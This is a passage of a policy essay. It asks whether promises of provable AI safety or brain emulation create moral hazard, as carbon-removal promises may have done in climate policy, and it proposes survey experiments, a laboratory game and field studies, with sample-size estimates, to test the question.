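A carbon tax raises household bills, so voters have an incentive to believe it is unnecessary. Most people would notice little effect from rules on AI testing, apart from slower access to new products. Respondents in all seven countries surveyed in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* preferred safety to innovation. Developers and their investors bear much more of the cost of such rules, and a laboratory that delays a release may lose customers to a rival. Their best climate parallel is the companies that bought cheap offsets after their sustainability ratings fell, mainly when cutting their own emissions was expensive.

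The clearest reason to expect less deterrence in AI is the difference in accounting rules. Under a net zero target, a tonne removed later can make up for a tonne emitted now, but AI safety has no equivalent of the tonne. A regulator could create one, for example through a licensing rule that let a company release a model that had failed a safety test if it promised to verify the model within two years. The EU's climate rules show that lawmakers can easily write such an exchange into law, but they don't show how many emissions cuts it has replaced.

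Money spent on proofs or brain scans might otherwise pay for testing today's models. Carbon credits competed with emissions cuts for money at Delta Air Lines, but most large buyers spent too little on credits to take much away from emissions cuts. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is also tiny compared with global spending on AI. It could draw more away from other AI safety work if skilled researchers are scarcer than money.

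Politicians who promise carbon removal for 2050 will probably have left office before anyone can tell whether it failed. Software proofs give much faster feedback, because a program can check them at once. Promises to prove a whole AI system safe are more like carbon removal, because an error in the proof's model of the world might be discovered only after an accident. Brain emulation lies in between, because funders can see whether researchers have emulated a worm or a fly on schedule, but powerful AI could arrive before anyone declares the larger project a failure. The climate record shows that promised capacity often arrives late, but it is much less clear whether governments cut emissions faster once they notice the delay.

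### Two inferences that fail

Surveys on climate do not establish that moral hazard is absent there, because they cannot exclude a small effect and mostly tested balanced texts. They are therefore not evidence that very ambitious AI safety projects are harmless.

Even if AI safety research had no effect on public attitudes, it could still increase risk. A laboratory's managers might release a model a month early because they expect new proof tools to catch any problems later, and a survey of voters would not detect this. Emulation research could also speed up the development of dangerous AI, as its critics fear, without making anyone complacent.

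The opposite inference is that because promises of carbon removal delayed emissions cuts, promises about AI safety will delay regulation. That premise is also uncertain, because the case studies have no comparison cases. The strongest examples depend on accounting rules that have no close equivalent in AI policy.

A promise of proof might even make strict rules easier to pass. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 63 percent of voters chose a ban on more powerful AI until research proves it safe, while 17 percent chose no regulation. Some politicians might accept such a ban only because they expect the proof to come and the ban to end. Net zero targets may have won support in a similar way. But if the proof never came, the politicians who had accepted the ban would face growing pressure to settle for weaker rules.

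### A study that would test the question

Researchers could begin with a public experiment like Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's, in which participants did not know what the study was about. Everyone would read the same opening paragraph on the risks of advanced AI. One group would then read about an unrelated topic. Each of the other four would read a description of either provable safety or brain emulation, in either a balanced or a promotional version. All of these texts would be the same length. The promotional versions matter because a company seeking investors would probably not write a balanced description.

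The main outcomes would be support for mandatory safety testing and for a law that blocks the release of risky systems. Researchers could also reuse questions from *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which measured support for slowing AI development and banning certain advanced systems. Participants could keep a small payment or give it to a group that campaigns for AI regulation. A second survey a month later would show whether any change lasted.

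Such a study must be large. The table gives the sample sizes needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference between two groups at the usual 5 percent significance level.

| Difference to detect | People in each group | Total for five groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 SD | About 390 | About 1,950 |
| 0.1 SD | About 1,570 | About 7,850 |
| 0.05 SD | About 6,300 | About 31,500 |

A target of 0.1 SD seems a reasonable compromise, because an effect of that size could still decide a close vote. Comparing four texts with one control group involves four tests, and each could produce a false positive by chance. With the simplest correction, dividing the significance level by four, researchers need about 2,230 people in each group. If the true effect is zero, an equivalence test needs about 1,710 per group, before any such correction, to show that the effect is within 0.1 SD of zero. Researchers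 should also recruit extra people to make up for those who skip the second survey.

A separate part of the experiment could copy the nudge studies' design. Half the participants would vote on public funding for provable safety before voting on mandatory testing, and the other half would vote in the opposite order. If support for testing were lower among people who had already voted for the funding, that might be because they felt they had dealt with the problem.

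Researchers need separate experiments for officials and laboratory staff, because their decisions differ from a voter's. Officials could read about a proposed testing law and recommend how strict it should be and when it should start. Half would also read that a government agency expects to be able to verify AI systems within three years. With 200 officials in each group, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 0.28 standard deviations or more, but they could improve precision by asking each official to judge several cases.

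Laboratory staff could judge a more immediate problem, in which a model has failed one safety test in twenty, a competitor will release a similar model next month, and managers must decide what to do. Some participants would learn that a verification team expects a proof in six months. All participants would then choose whether to release the model, how long to delay it and how many people to assign to further testing. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) is a precedent for running the same experiment with specialists and the public. It told AI researchers and members of the public either that safeguards against suffering in an AI system existed or that they did not, then asked whether they supported the project.

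A laboratory game could separate the effect of a real improvement in safety from the effect of a promised one. Pairs of players would compete for a prize by deploying a technology or waiting, as in Stafford and colleagues' model. In one group, the powerful version of the technology would have a 25 percent chance of destroying both players' earnings, and in a second group, a 15 percent chance. A third group would face the 25 percent risk but hear that it might fall to 15 percent in a later round. If the third group deployed sooner than the first, the promise would have made players less careful, whereas if it waited longer, the promise would have encouraged patience.

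Answers to imagined cases may not match what people do at work, so researchers would also need laboratories' records. They could compare testing hours, failed tests and release dates before and after a company announced a large verification project, and check whether the same measures changed at companies that did not. Because companies choose when to make announcements, the comparison would have the same selection problem as the studies of carbon credits. A funder could reduce this problem by randomly choosing which qualified laboratories receive money for verification first. There are only a handful of leading developers, so such a trial could detect only very large effects. The laboratories would also have to agree to share records they normally keep secret.
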